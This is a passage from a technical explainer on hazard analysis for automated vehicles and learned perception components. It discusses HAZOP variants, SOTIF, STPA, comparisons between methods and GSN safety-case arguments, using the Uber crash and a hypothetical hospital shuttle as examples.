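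"Late" therefore describes the prediction of the collision but not the detection of the person. The car approached the site at 45 mph and was still more than 100 m away 5.6 seconds before impact. A car braking hard, at about 7 m/s², can stop from 45 mph in about 29 m. By 1.2 seconds before impact, only about 21 m remained, and stopping from 40 mph takes about 23 m even if the brakes act instantly. A team that applied "late" only to the moment of detection would have concluded that the system had plenty of time to stop.

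"Intermittent" fits the crash better. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, the system predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in the neighbouring lane would travel in the same direction as the Uber, and that an unknown object would stay still. Whenever the classification changed, the software also treated Herzberg as a new object and lost her earlier path, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road.

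A HAZOP team that applied the guide word "intermittent" to an object's classification would have asked what the tracking software does when the classification changes. To answer, the team would have needed someone who knew that the software discarded the object's history. In Molloy and McDermid's tables for cruise control and lane centring, most of the "intermittent" rows list erratic driving as the consequence. A team that wrote the same thing for the Uber would have missed the problem, because the car failed to brake for the pedestrian rather than driving erratically.

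The design intent was also at fault. WNYC quotes the NTSB as finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". IEEE Spectrum reports that the system could not classify anyone as a pedestrian unless they were near a crosswalk. If the stated intent was to recognise pedestrians at crosswalks, failing to recognise Herzberg was not a deviation, and a worksheet based on that intent would not have included it.

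Someone who knew the road might have questioned the intent. The median had brick paving that looked like a path, although signs prohibited crossing there. After the crash, the city counted 66 pedestrians in 24 hours on that stretch of road, though an event at a nearby business may have raised the number.

Filling in the worksheet's safeguards column could have exposed another weakness. Uber's design excluded emergency braking when it could only reduce the force of a crash, not prevent it, and relied on the operator instead. The company had also deactivated the Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and emergency braking, and cut the number of operators in the car from two to one. The safeguard in the row for "late" would therefore have been one person, with about a second to act if she waited for the system to recognise the danger.

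A HAZOP limited to perception would not have examined whether the operator was likely to be watching the road. The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was that the operator was distracted by her mobile phone. It also found that Uber had not adequately recognised or countered people's tendency to stop paying attention when automation usually works. To examine this, a HAZOP team would have had to make the operator's monitoring a separate node.

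The guide words can describe what went wrong in the crash, but they are easier to apply now that the outcome is known, so this is weak evidence that a team in 2017 would have found the hazard. Even finding it might not have prevented the crash. The NTSB concluded that Uber did not adequately manage the "anticipated safety risk" of the system's functional limitations, which suggests that the company already expected some of the danger.

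### Looking inside the model: HILLS

The rows so far treat perception as a unit and examine only its output. In *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Conmy and colleagues also apply guide words to the development of a learned component and to its internal layers. They tried their method, HILLS, on an underwater vehicle that uses a camera and the YOLO vision program to find a dock.

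HILLS has three levels. The system level resembles an ordinary HAZOP of the vehicle's hardware, software and data flows. The machine learning (ML) lifecycle level covers building and deploying the model, including collecting and labelling data. The inner-model level covers the layers of the neural network, or blocks of layers if the network is large. Problems at the two lower levels are called latent hazards, because they can cause harm only through their effect on the vehicle.

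At the lifecycle level, "more" and "less" refer to the amount of data, and "part of" means an incomplete definition or setting. Qi and colleagues also introduce five guide words for the lower levels:

- "wrong", for an incorrect setting or value
- "invalid", for data that may conflict with another component
- "incomplete", for data with something missing
- "perturbed", for data that an outside attacker has altered
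- "incapable", for data that nobody can label

The rows below come from the underwater vehicle.

| Level | Node and deviation | Effect | Cause | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | Data from camera to classifier: no action | Erratic path | Temporary loss of sensor data | Add acoustic guidance |
| ML lifecycle | Labelling: wrong label | Low prediction accuracy | A person labels data incorrectly | Check the labels |
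| ML lifecycle | Data collection: attacked | Poisoned data | Contaminated input data | Check where the data came from |
| Inner model | Feature extraction: wrong extracting | Wrong outputs | Wrong hyperparameter setting | Use explanation tools to locate the problem |
| Inner model | Feature extraction: wrong extracting | "Dying ReLU" problem | Learning rate too high | Choose a suitable learning rate |

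The system-level row is useful in the usual way, because its deviation is easy to recognise and acoustic guidance gives the vehicle another way to find the dock if the camera fails. The labelling row is useful too, because people do the labelling and can write down its intent and check it. A developer could have two people label the same thousand images and measure how often they disagree.

The first "wrong extracting" row is much less helpful. A feature is a pattern that a layer of the network responds to, and a hyperparameter is a setting that engineers choose before training. Nobody specifies which features each layer should extract, because training determines them. Engineers can therefore only infer wrong extraction from wrong outputs, which the row already lists as the effect. The row also does not specify which hyperparameter is wrong or what value would be right. For "imprecise extracting",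 another inner-model deviation, the table lists too few layers as the cause and more layers as the remedy, but engineers would have to train and test a deeper network to learn whether it was any better.

The "dying ReLU" row is more informative because it describes a recognisable defect. A ReLU unit computes *f*(*x*) = max(0, *x*), so it outputs zero for any negative input. If a large training step makes the unit's input negative for every training image, its output stays at zero and ordinary training no longer changes the unit. Engineers can count the inactive units and reduce the learning rate, which controls the size of the training steps. However, a network with many inactive units may still find the dock reliably, so engineers would have to measure the defect's effect on detection to connect it to a hazard.

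Qi and colleagues let a team stop before analysing the inner model if it has already dealt with all the hazards, because they assume that remedies are easier to apply at the higher levels. They try to connect the levels through shared guide words, for example by asking whether "no localisation" in the ML lifecycle is related to "no action" in the system. They acknowledge that this works only if analysts choose identical words, and that the choice is often a matter of taste. They also propose a Bayesian network, a diagram that links causes and effects by conditional probabilities. The probabilities in their example are illustrative, and they describe using such a network with HILLS in practice as an open challenge.

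### Turning deviations into test images

An engineer may learn more about when a vision program will fail by examining the scene than by examining the network. *CV-HAZOP* (Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, 2015) takes this approach to choose difficult test images systematically. CV stands for computer vision.

Testers need to choose which images to test because testing every image is impossible. A small greyscale image of 640 × 480 pixels, with 256 possible shades per pixel, can take 256^(640×480) forms, or about 10^739,811. They would like to group similar images and test one from each group, but they have no mathematical definition of, for example, all the images that show a tree.

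Zendel and colleagues instead follow information from the scene to the program. Light leaves a source, passes through a medium such as air or fog, and reflects off objects. A camera then turns it into data for the vision program. They define a hazard as any circumstance that causes a loss of information along the way. They divided this model into seven locations with 52 parameters and chose 17 guide words, including new ones for patterns in space and time. That gave 52 × 17 = 884 combinations. A combination could have several meanings or none, and the final list contained 947 meaningful entries. Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger report that nine computer vision experts worked on the analysis for a year.

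The next table gives four of their examples, with hypothetical test images for the hospital shuttle in the last column.

| Guide word | Deviation in the scene | Test image for the shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| No | A surface reflects no light | A person in matt black clothing in a building's shadow |
| Part of | One object partly hides another | A wheelchair user half hidden by a parked van |
| Where else | Light reaches the camera from an unexpected direction | A person standing below a window that reflects the sun |
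| Temporal periodic | A light flickers 50 times a second | A sequence showing a person under a faulty lamp at a covered entrance |

These rows name conditions in which the detector might miss someone, which the term "false negative" does not. Engineers first have to remove entries outside the shuttle's task and operating domain. The shuttle runs only in daylight, for instance, so they can leave out scenes lit only by street lamps. They can then photograph the remaining conditions and test the detector on them.

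Zendel and colleagues checked existing sets of test images against their list, then ran six stereo matching programs, which estimate distance by comparing images from two cameras. The programs performed clearly worse on the hazards than on average. *Analyzing Computer Vision Data* (Zendel et al., 2017) later tested nine programs on five data sets, using a checklist tailored to stereo vision. Images with listed hazards again tended to be the difficult ones, and the paper also listed test cases missing from all five sets. By 2023, the list had more than 1,000 entries, and automatic classifiers could pick out images with hazards from raw recordings (Zendel, *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications*).

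This is better evidence than a worked example, because the experimenters compared the experts' predictions with how actual programs performed. However, the results concern stereo matching, and a network that recognises pedestrians may have different weaknesses. The experiments also cannot show that the list is complete. A network might fail because of a pattern in its training images that an expert looking at the scene would not suspect.

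*Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (2020) recommends HAZOP as one way to choose targeted test cases for deep neural networks, but warns that results from artificial images are reliable only if testers show the images are valid substitutes for real ones. A computer-generated wheelchair user behind a computer-generated van may be easier or harder to detect than a real one. A deliberately difficult test set also contains far more hard cases than ordinary driving, so a detector's error rate on it is not its failure rate in use. Estimating that failure rate requires a representative sample of actual operation.

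### Hazards from accurate outputs

A perception component can contribute to a hazard even when its output is accurate. In *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, Smith, Denney and Pai (2020) classify dangerous outputs into four "hazard contribution modes", based on whether the output is accurate and whether the component is performing as its developers expected from pre-deployment validation.

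| | Accurate output | Output with error |
|---|---|---|
| Expected performance | A car correctly locates lane markings that road workers have removed but that are still visible, and follows them into the next lane | Sensor errors make the lane boundary seem farther away than it is |
| Unexpected performance | An unmanned aircraft banks left to avoid a collision, as its training rewarded, when the rules of the air require both aircraft to bank right | A detector misses a pedestrian in dark clothes against a dark background |

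The classification depends on separating accuracy, the component's requirement and the safety limit. Suppose a lane detector counts as accurate if its error is at most 10 cm, and meets its requirement if the error is at most 20 cm. In a narrow lane through road works, the car may be able to tolerate only 8 cm. An output with a 9 cm error would then be accurate, meet the requirement and still be unsafe. This gives a HAZOP team a reason to ask what would happen if the output were correct by the developers' measure, as well as how it could be wrong.

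In the example of the removed markings, the car leaves its lane, but whether the component made a mistake depends on the standard of comparison. Molloy and McDermid's lane table has a row for software that recognises other markings as lane markings, and a team could put the old paint there. But Smith and colleagues count the same output as accurate because the software has located the old paint correctly.

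Smith and colleagues suggest different remedies for expected and unexpected performance. Developers can prevent much of the expected kind by including known dangerous conditions in the training data and penalising unsafe outputs during training. For the unexpected kind, developers also need protection during operation, such as monitors that detect unsafe outputs and different components that perform the same function. The unexpected column of such an analysis is hard to fill in advance, because once the team can name a condition, it can add that condition to the training data. Smith and colleagues offer their categories as a guide to systematic thinking and do not claim that they are complete.

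### Missing intent and shared causes

The team examines different things under each method, but none supplies the missing design intent for a learned component. Part of that intent is in the labels. If the people who labelled the hospital shuttle's images skipped anyone more than 80% hidden, the detector learned from that rule whether or not the safety team knew about it. A team can recover some of the intent by reading the labelling instructions and inspecting examples, but it cannot infer from them how the detector will treat every new image.

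A row such as "the detector misses a pedestrian" may describe a failure that affects one pedestrian in a hundred or one in a million, and engineers cannot simply take the rate from the detector's own confidence. Molloy and McDermid give the example of a model that is "93% certain" an object is a pedestrian, and caution that such figures are usually not statistically robust. Models are often overconfident about inputs that were rare in their training data, the same inputs a HAZOP team is likely to worry about. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) pairs HAZOP with a fault tree, but the failure rates for the tree have to come from testing.

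Engineers usually compensate for an unreliable sensor by adding a different type. Molloy and McDermid analyse each type of sensor separately, because each can fail in its own way, and expect another sensor to meet some of the resulting safety requirements. This works only to the extent that the sensors fail independently. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss one pedestrian in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both sensors will miss one pedestrian in a million. If a tenth of the camera's misses happen in conditions that also blind the lidar, such as dense fog, both will miss at least one pedestrian in 10,000, a hundred times as many.

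Two learned components can also share a gap in their training data, so both do badly with wheelchair users, for example. If a worksheet covers one sensor at a time, fog can appear in both tables without anyone considering the two rows together. Molloy and McDermid recognise that perception systems may be prone to many failures of this kind, but leave analysing them to future work.

Their method also needs an identifiable boundary between perception and decision-making. An end-to-end driving model is a learned system that turns sensor data directly into a planned path or driving commands, and it may have no separate world model for a team to inspect. The team could still apply guide words such as Bagschik's "physically not possible" to the path, but it would have no list of detected objects to which it could apply "intermittent" or "other than". It would learn that the path might be wrong,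 but not whether the system had missed a pedestrian or had detected one and planned badly.

A team can also choose a broader node from the start. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) applies SHARD's guide words to a "robotic service", which may include sensing, decision-making and movement. This keeps attention on what the robot does for the person it is helping, and analysts do not need to separate perception cleanly from decisions. They must still decide what each guide word means for the service. As Guiochet notes, HAZOP has no systematic procedure for adapting guide words to a new field, so the choice depends on the expertise of whoever sets up the study.

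## Hazards that arise without a fault

A HAZOP team compares what a system might do with what its designers intended, so it can overlook a hazard that arises while every part works as specified. Sometimes the specification is inadequate. Correa-Jullian, Grimstad and colleagues (2023), in *Proceedings of the 4th International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety*, point out that behaviour specified as safe for normal conditions may become unsafe in conditions nobody foresaw. In other cases, parts that behave acceptably on their own are dangerous together.

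Molloy and McDermid describe a Peugeot 508 that ran off a motorway onto the verge under its driver assistance system while the driver sat in the back. A water bottle applied the steering force that the system used to detect a driver's hands. The force sensor had not failed, since there was a force on the wheel. The mistake was in the design, which treated that force as proof that someone was driving.

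### SOTIF: low sun on a wet road

The functional safety standard ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by broken parts and software errors. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which concerns hazards that arise although nothing has broken, including those from misuse that designers could reasonably foresee. It appeared in a preliminary version in 2019 and as a full standard in 2022.

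The hospital shuttle can illustrate its main terms. Suppose the shuttle travels at 20 km/h, or 5.56 m/s, and takes 0.5 s to start braking after it detects someone. It brakes at 5 m/s² on a dry road and 3 m/s² on a wet one. With speed *v*, delay *t* and braking rate *a*, its stopping distance is

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*).

The vehicle's stopping distance is 5.9 m on a dry road and 7.9 m on a wet one. The engineers calculated only the dry figure, added about a metre, and specified that the detector must report a person from at least 7 m away in any daylight. It can detect people from 30 m away under cloud, but from only 7 m when low sun shines into the camera.

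| Conditions | Detection distance | Stopping distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudy, dry | 30 m | 5.9 m | The shuttle stops in time |
| Low sun, dry | 7 m | 5.9 m | It stops with 1.1 m to spare |
| Cloudy, wet | 30 m | 7.9 m | It stops in time |
| Low sun, wet | 7 m | 7.9 m | It hits the person at about 8.5 km/h |

In the last row, the detector and the brakes both meet their specifications. A HAZOP team that examined them as separate nodes could find no deviation in either. Under the standard, the problem would be a functional insufficiency, which is a weakness in the specification or in the system's performance. This example has both kinds, because 7 m is too short a requirement for a wet road and the camera performs poorly in glare. The low sun and wet road are the triggering conditions, the circumstances in which the insufficiency leads to dangerous behaviour.

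ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios into four areas according to whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Engineers have considered the scenario and have grounds to think the system handles it | Engineers know that the system handles the scenario badly |
| Unknown | The system would handle the scenario, but nobody has considered it | The system would handle the scenario badly, and nobody has considered it |

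Low sun on a wet road starts in the bottom right of the table. It moves up when someone does the calculation or a test driver has a near miss. If the engineers then limit the shuttle to 15 km/h when the sun is low, it can stop on a wet road in 5.0 m, and the scenario moves to the top left. They still have to check that the remaining risk is acceptable. A wet road also reflects sunlight, so a detection distance measured in dry weather may be too optimistic.

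Developers try to shrink both the known and the unknown hazardous areas. They can work through the known area as a list, but they have to explore the unknown area by analysis and testing, and they cannot directly count what remains in it. Molloy and McDermid consider it unclear whether the emerging SOTIF methods are rich enough for increasingly complex systems.

Finding these hazards requires more than a list of dangerous traffic situations. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a literature review, distinguishes such situations from complete critical scenarios, which also include a triggering condition. "A person steps out ahead of the shuttle" describes only a situation. If the triggering condition is sunlight, testers who reproduce the situation on a cloudy day will see the shuttle stop every time.

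### How STPA works

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from how a system is controlled rather than from deviations. Nancy Leveson, an American safety engineer, developed it in response to products' growing complexity and dependence on software. The method treats an accident as a failure to keep a system within safe limits, whether or not a component has failed. Accounts divide the method into two to five steps, but the work is much the same.

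The analysts begin with losses, such as a death or injury, and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw a control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. Each controller sends control actions to the thing it controls and receives feedback from it. Each also has a process model, which is its information about the current state of that thing. A person's process model is what they believe, and a program's is the stored values it acts on.

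Next, the analysts take each control action and look for circumstances in which it would be unsafe. *Applying systems-theoretic process analysis in the context of cooperative driving* (2019) lists four kinds of unsafe control action:

- the controller does not provide the action when safety requires it
- the controller provides the action when doing so is hazardous
- the controller provides it too early, too late or out of sequence
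- the controller stops it too soon or continues it for too long

Finally, the analysts look for loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe action could occur or how a safe command could fail to take effect. The cause could be a broken sensor, but it could also be a controller misinterpreting correct feedback or two controllers acting on different information.

The first, third and fourth of the four kinds roughly correspond to the HAZOP guide words "no", "early", "late", "less" and "more". The second has no direct counterpart, because HAZOP looks for deviations from the design intent, while an STPA team asks whether an action would be hazardous in a particular context, even if the designer intended it.

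Developers adopted STPA to find hazards that arise without a fault. *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (2017) applied it to a fully automated vehicle project at the supplier Continental because the usual analyses under ISO 26262 looked for component failures. In *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, thought STPA might be better than older methods at finding dangerous interactions, whether they came from a failure or from a deficiency in the intended function.

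### A handover from car to driver

A hypothetical car drives itself on motorways and lets the driver read or watch a film until it signals them to take over. This is Level 3 on the SAE scale of driving automation. The car sounds a chime before it reaches the end of its operating domain. When it detects force on the steering wheel, it fades out its own steering over two seconds.

The loss is death or injury, and one hazard that can lead to it is a moving car that nobody is steering. On a bend with a radius of 500 m, a car that continues straight at 25 m/s moves 0.9 m sideways relative to the lane in 1.2 s, or 30 m of travel, which is enough for a 1.8 m wide car in the centre of a 3.6 m lane to start leaving it.

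The control structure has two controllers, the driver and the automated system, and both can steer the wheels. The system gets feedback about the driver from the force on the steering wheel, and the driver gets feedback about the system from the chime and a symbol on the dashboard. The control action in the next table is the system fading out its own steering.

| Kind of unsafe control action | In the handover | Possible result |
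|---|---|---|
| Not provided | The system keeps steering when the driver swerves round debris | The car resists the swerve and hits the debris |
| Provided | The system fades out its steering when the driver is not ready | Nobody steers the car through the bend |
| Wrong time or order | The system starts to fade out before it sounds the chime | The driver learns too late that they must steer |
| Wrong duration | The fade stops halfway | The system still pulls at the wheel while the driver tries to steer |

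In the team's loss scenario for the second row, the driver is still reading and rests a knee against the wheel. The sensor measures the force correctly and the software applies its rule correctly, but the system's process model now records that the driver is steering. The driver has heard the chime but believes the car will wait. The system fades out its steering, and the car leaves its lane.

The team might derive a requirement that the system keep steering until a camera also shows that the driver has watched the road for two seconds. If the driver does not respond within ten seconds, the car should slow down and stop. The team would then need to examine stopping as a new control action, because stopping in a motorway lane is itself dangerous.

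A HAZOP could identify the same hazard if the team included the driver's readiness in the design intent. Guiochet's study of the robotic walker included a similar condition, that the robot be in front of the patient. In *System of Systems Hazard Analysis Using HAZOP and FTA*, Muram, Javed and Punnekkat applied guide words to the messages between machines in a quarry with driverless haulers. One deviation they found was a mission sent to the wrong hauler, which might then enter an area where people are working. A HAZOP team's findings therefore depend partly on whether it treats interactions as nodes. In STPA, analysts model these interactions from the start, as part of the control structure.

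STPA has difficulty with shared control. Molloy and McDermid found limitations when they applied it to Level 2 systems, in which the car steers and controls its speed but the driver must supervise throughout. One likely reason is that the safety of each controller's action depends on what the other does. If a pedestrian steps out, the driver may not brake because they expect the system to, and the outcome then depends on whether it does. This dependence is hard to show in a table with one row per controller and action. Molloy and McDermid add that analysts can extend STPA's models to handle shared control, and they see merit in using STPA to analyse a whole vehicle.

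### Running the methods on the same system

*Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods* (Sun, Li and Zio, 2021) compares HAZOP and STPA with two other methods by applying all four to automatic emergency braking. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) identifies how each component could fail and traces the effects upwards. The functional resonance analysis method (FRAM) examines how ordinary variations in several activities can combine.

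Sun and his colleagues judged the methods by the unified theory of acceptance and use of technology, a model of why people adopt information systems. This is a reasonable way to find out which methods suit engineers who work on automated vehicles, but it does not measure how many of the braking system's hazards each method found or missed. Sun's team also discussed combining the methods.

A published analysis may be incomplete, which makes it harder to compare HAZOP with STPA. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) judged a language model against an expert STPA of emergency braking, and noted that the paper that published the STPA had left out the last two of five steps, including the search for causal scenarios. A HAZOP worksheet has a column for causes in every row, so it would look more thorough than an STPA cut short in this way.

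The most detailed figures come from *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017), which compares the two methods on a forward collision avoidance system. The system warns the driver, then brakes if the driver does not react. The researchers took its description from patents and published papers. One of them had already done the STPA for an earlier study. A second, who had experience with safety-critical systems, did the FMEA from the same documents without reviewing the STPA results. Neither had a time limit. They did not record their hours precisely, but afterwards judged that the two analyses had taken about the same effort.

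The STPA produced 22 hazards and the FMEA 21. The overlap depends on how one counts:

| | Counting STPA entries | Counting FMEA entries |
|---|---|---|
| Found by both methods | 11 | 13 |
| Found by one method only | 11 | 8 |
| Total | 22 | 21 |

The numbers in the first row differ because two of the STPA entries each match two FMEA entries. The paper's diagram shows 9 hazards found only by STPA, which is 22 minus the 13 counted as common, while its detailed table lists 11. Both counts come from the same analyses and differ only in how the entries are matched.

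Six of those 11 entries also come from two signals, one carrying the collision assessment and the other setting how hard to brake. The STPA analyst recorded each signal three times, as missing, as incorrect and as a false alarm. Another analyst might have found just as much with two entries, so a larger total can reflect finer divisions in the worksheet.

The STPA and FMEA lists each missed at least one serious hazard that the other included. Only the STPA list included automatic braking when there was no need for it, while only the FMEA list included a failure to switch to manual braking and an attacker who impersonates a measuring device.

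Sulaman and colleagues concluded that the methods gave similar results. Both identified almost the same number of software hazards, although finding such hazards is one of STPA's claimed strengths. However, STPA gave more detailed causes, especially for communication errors such as delayed messages. Neither method identified a hazard from human error, which the researchers attributed to how little the system involves people. The study is therefore a poor test of the methods for cases like the motorway handover. Because only one analyst used each method, the study also cannot separate the effect of the method from that of the analyst.

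Earlier comparisons had favoured STPA more strongly. Sulaman and colleagues describe one in which an STPA of an air traffic procedure identified 19 safety requirements that neither of two official documents contained. However, they note that people who had developed STPA, or helped develop it, carried out the earlier comparisons with methods such as FMEA. The 19 requirements may still be valid, but independent repetitions would be more convincing.

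Studies of vessels have the same problem with counting. *Reliability and risk analysis of hydrogen fuel cell propulsion on autonomous vessel* compared STPA with HAZID, a broad early search for hazards. The HAZID produced 40 design-based risks, and the STPA produced 44 unsafe control actions. These counts can't be used to judge which method was better, because a single risk, such as a hydrogen leak, might result from several unsafe control actions or from none.

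*Empirical studies of methods for safety and security co-analysis of autonomous boat* (Torkildson, 2018) compared three ways of analysing safety and security together. STPA with its security extension could help analysts find more hazards than FMVEA, a version of FMEA that includes security weaknesses, but it could also take longer. The extra time may partly explain the extra hazards, which an experimenter could test by giving each team the same number of hours.

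Studies of working machines and ships have also compared HAZOP directly with other methods. *Hazard analysis of an autonomous container handling system* applied HAZOP and STPA to a machine intended to work in mixed traffic rather than in its own fenced-off area, and defined categories for comparing the two methods. *Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Applied to the Operation of Fully Autonomous Vessels* compared STPA with CHAZOP, the version of HAZOP for computer control, and with a functional form of FMEA. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Towards applicability evaluation of hazard analysis methods for autonomous ships*, assessed 29 methods against criteria based on the characteristics of such ships. Criteria like these can help a developer choose which methods to try, but they don't measure how many hazards a team using those methods would miss.

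To learn how well each method finds hazards, experimenters would need several teams per method and a way to check the teams' lists. They could plant known hazards in a design, or wait to see which problems appear in service. Without such a check, they couldn't tell whether a long list contained duplicates and trivial entries, or whether it missed the only fatal hazard, which a shorter list might include.

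### A hybrid for finding driving scenarios

Since each method can find hazards that another misses, some researchers have combined them. Kramer, Neurohr and colleagues published one combined method in 2020, as part of the German PEGASUS project on testing automated vehicles. Their example was a "highway chauffeur", a conceptual system for driving on German motorways at up to 130 km/h, but not through roadworks or in extreme weather.

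The team first models how information flows between the system's functions. It then examines the whole vehicle, combining basic scenarios with basic manoeuvres such as following, braking or changing lane. The keywords include "too late" and "more" from HAZOP, and "physically not possible" from earlier work on driver assistance. Others, such as "provided in inappropriate context" and "stopped too soon", come from STPA.

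One column of the worksheet records the context in which the behaviour would be correct. Hard braking, for example, is correct when the car in front stops suddenly. The same braking with a clear road ahead becomes hazardous if another car is close behind, and a separate column records that extra condition. Analysts can therefore record a dangerous action without having to find a fault.

The team next applies the keywords to the input, computation and output of each function, and notes what in the environment could trigger an error. It also estimates whether a human driver would cope with the same conditions. If people would struggle too, the automated system may not have introduced a new risk. If the team finds dangerous vehicle behaviour that is missing from the first worksheet, it adds it there.

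Kramer and colleagues combine conditions with an environment fault tree, which adds gates to an ordinary fault tree so that an error spreads only while some condition holds outside the vehicle. For the shuttle, one gate would stand for low sun and another for the wet road, and the tree would show that the collision requires both.

In one highway chauffeur scenario, fog weakens the lidar as the car enters a tunnel, where poor light affects the cameras. A much slower car then cuts in from the left, outside the view of the front radar.

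The method also estimates how often such a combination occurs. Let *e*ᵢ be the probability of meeting condition *i*, and μᵢ the probability that the error spreads when the condition is present. For one combination of conditions *Z*ⱼ, Kramer and colleagues estimate the probability of hazard *H* as

*P*(*H* | *Z*ⱼ) ≤ ∏ μᵢ*e*ᵢ,

where the product runs over all the conditions in the combination. If the team does not know an error rate, it cautiously uses μᵢ = 1.

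Suppose the shuttle meets low sun in 2% of its driving and a wet road in 10%. With both error rates set to 1, the formula gives 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002, or 0.2%. But low sun is common on winter mornings, when roads are often wet. If half of the low-sun driving is on wet roads, the real figure is 1%, five times the supposed upper limit. The method's search for common causes should reveal such connections, but the formula has no term for them.

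Engineers can work backwards from a tolerable probability to the error rates that the system must achieve. They can also reduce exposure by restricting the operating domain, or reduce severity by making the vehicle drive more slowly. Kramer and colleagues showed that the method was usable on the highway chauffeur, but did not determine how well it finds hazards compared with STPA.

### Where STPA meets a learned component

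STPA can show why a learned component's error matters. For the shuttle, it could lead to the requirement that the detector report a person at least 8 m away when the sun is low and the road is wet. The corresponding loss scenario might be "the detector does not report the person because of glare". Analysts can write this scenario and still not know which people, clothes or angles of sunlight will cause a miss, or how often, and a HAZOP team has the same problem.

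Molloy and McDermid chose HAZOP over STPA for perception because a camera and its software process information, so a model of information flow seemed to fit them better. Waymo regards STPA favorably but developed its own hazard analysis for the software that decides how its cars behave. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) surveys uses of STPA on systems with learned components and proposes a new practice for such systems.

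Loss scenarios are also harder to identify for a learned controller, because they depend on the process model. In the motorway handover, an engineer could find the stored value that recorded the driver as steering and trace it to the knee on the wheel. An end-to-end driving model may have no such value. If it steers towards a cyclist, the analysts can record the unsafe control action and its context, but may not know whether to require better detection or better prediction.

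## How a safety case argues that a system may operate

A safety case starts with its conclusion and works down to the evidence for it. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) shows each part of the argument as a box and joins the boxes with arrows. Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) has only three basic parts, so other information goes in the wording of a claim or in the text around it.

### The parts of an argument

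*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) describes the elements of GSN. The table below applies them to the hospital shuttle, which its engineers have limited to 15 km/h when the sun is low.

| GSN element | What it contains | CAE counterpart | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | A claim that needs support | Claim | The shuttle stops before it reaches a person in its path when the sun is low |
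| Strategy | How narrower goals support a broader one | Argument | Compare the detection distance with the stopping distance |
| Solution | Evidence | Evidence | A report on 98 test approaches towards a mannequin in low sun |
| Context | Information needed to interpret a goal or strategy | Wording of the claim | Hospital roads in daylight, at up to 15 km/h in low sun |
| Assumption | A condition the writers take as true | Wording of the claim or argument | The person is in view when the shuttle is 7 m away |
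| Justification | Why a goal or strategy is appropriate | Text of the argument | A wet road is the worst case for braking, because the shuttle does not run in snow or ice |

The argument's top goal is that the shuttle is acceptably safe to carry patients between the hospital's buildings. The strategy is to argue about each hazard the analysts found, so one of the next goals is the first example in the table. Two narrower goals support it. One is that the detector reports a person from at least 7 m away in low sun, which it did in all 98 test approaches. The other is that the shuttle can stop from 15 km/h within 5.0 m on a wet road, which it did in all 18 braking tests.

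Only one step here is deductive, so its conclusion must be true if its premises are. If the detector reports the person from 7 m away and the shuttle stops within 5.0 m, the shuttle has at least 2 m to spare. The other steps are inductive, because their premises support the conclusion without guaranteeing it. The detector could miss someone on the 99th approach, perhaps because that person is in a wheelchair and the mannequin was standing. The braking tests are also inductive evidence, but engineers have good reason from physics to expect similar results next time. The step from the separate hazards to the top goal depends on whether the analysts found all the important hazards.

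Wagner and Carlan (2024) write in *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* that arguments in safety cases are usually inductive. They call an argument valid if its premises give enough confidence in its conclusion, and sound if the premises are also true. Logicians use a stricter definition of "valid", in which the premises must guarantee the conclusion. Under the looser definition, two competent reviewers can disagree about whether an argument is valid, because each has to decide how much confidence is enough.

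### Drafting the argument with the requirements

Engineers have traditionally written the safety case after finishing the design and the other safety work, which can force them to rework the argument extensively. Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026) explain in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* that Kelly preferred to develop it in stages. In this approach, engineers write a preliminary version after reviewing the system's requirements and an interim version after the initial design and early validation. They complete the operational version, with all its evidence, before the system enters service.

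Loba and colleagues illustrate this approach with an automated truck that drives between logistics hubs. Its operating domain includes motorways and slip roads but excludes heavy snowfall. Heavy snow may still start during a journey, so the truck must be able to reach a safer state when it leaves its domain, for example by stopping on the hard shoulder. Engineers call this a minimal risk manoeuvre.

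The safety case starts with a general pattern that could suit many vehicles. Its top goal is that the vehicle does not cause unreasonable risk when it leaves its operating domain. Two narrower goals support this: the vehicle correctly classifies the conditions around it, and it recognises when they fall outside the domain. The pattern does not specify the conditions, because they differ between vehicles.

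Once the developers have defined the truck's operating domain, the writers add it as context. They split the goal about classifying conditions into one for road type and one for snowfall. The snowfall goal gives the engineers a reason to decide how much snow counts as heavy and which sensor will detect it while they can still change the design easily.

Loba and colleagues also find a gap in the pattern. It would allow the truck to correctly recognise that it had left its operating domain and then keep driving. They therefore add a goal that recognising the exit leads to the minimal risk manoeuvre, and specify evidence to support it. They note that such a gap should also be corrected in the general pattern, since other developers could otherwise copy the mistake.

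If the truck too often fails to notice heavy snow, the developers may change its sensors or restrict its operating domain further. The writers then have to revise the safety argument's goals, context and evidence to match. The example is deliberately small and has no test results from a real truck. It shows how drafting an argument can reveal a missing requirement, but it can't show how often developers would find such gaps, because Loba and colleagues wrote both the pattern and its gap.

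### UL 4600: a standard for the case

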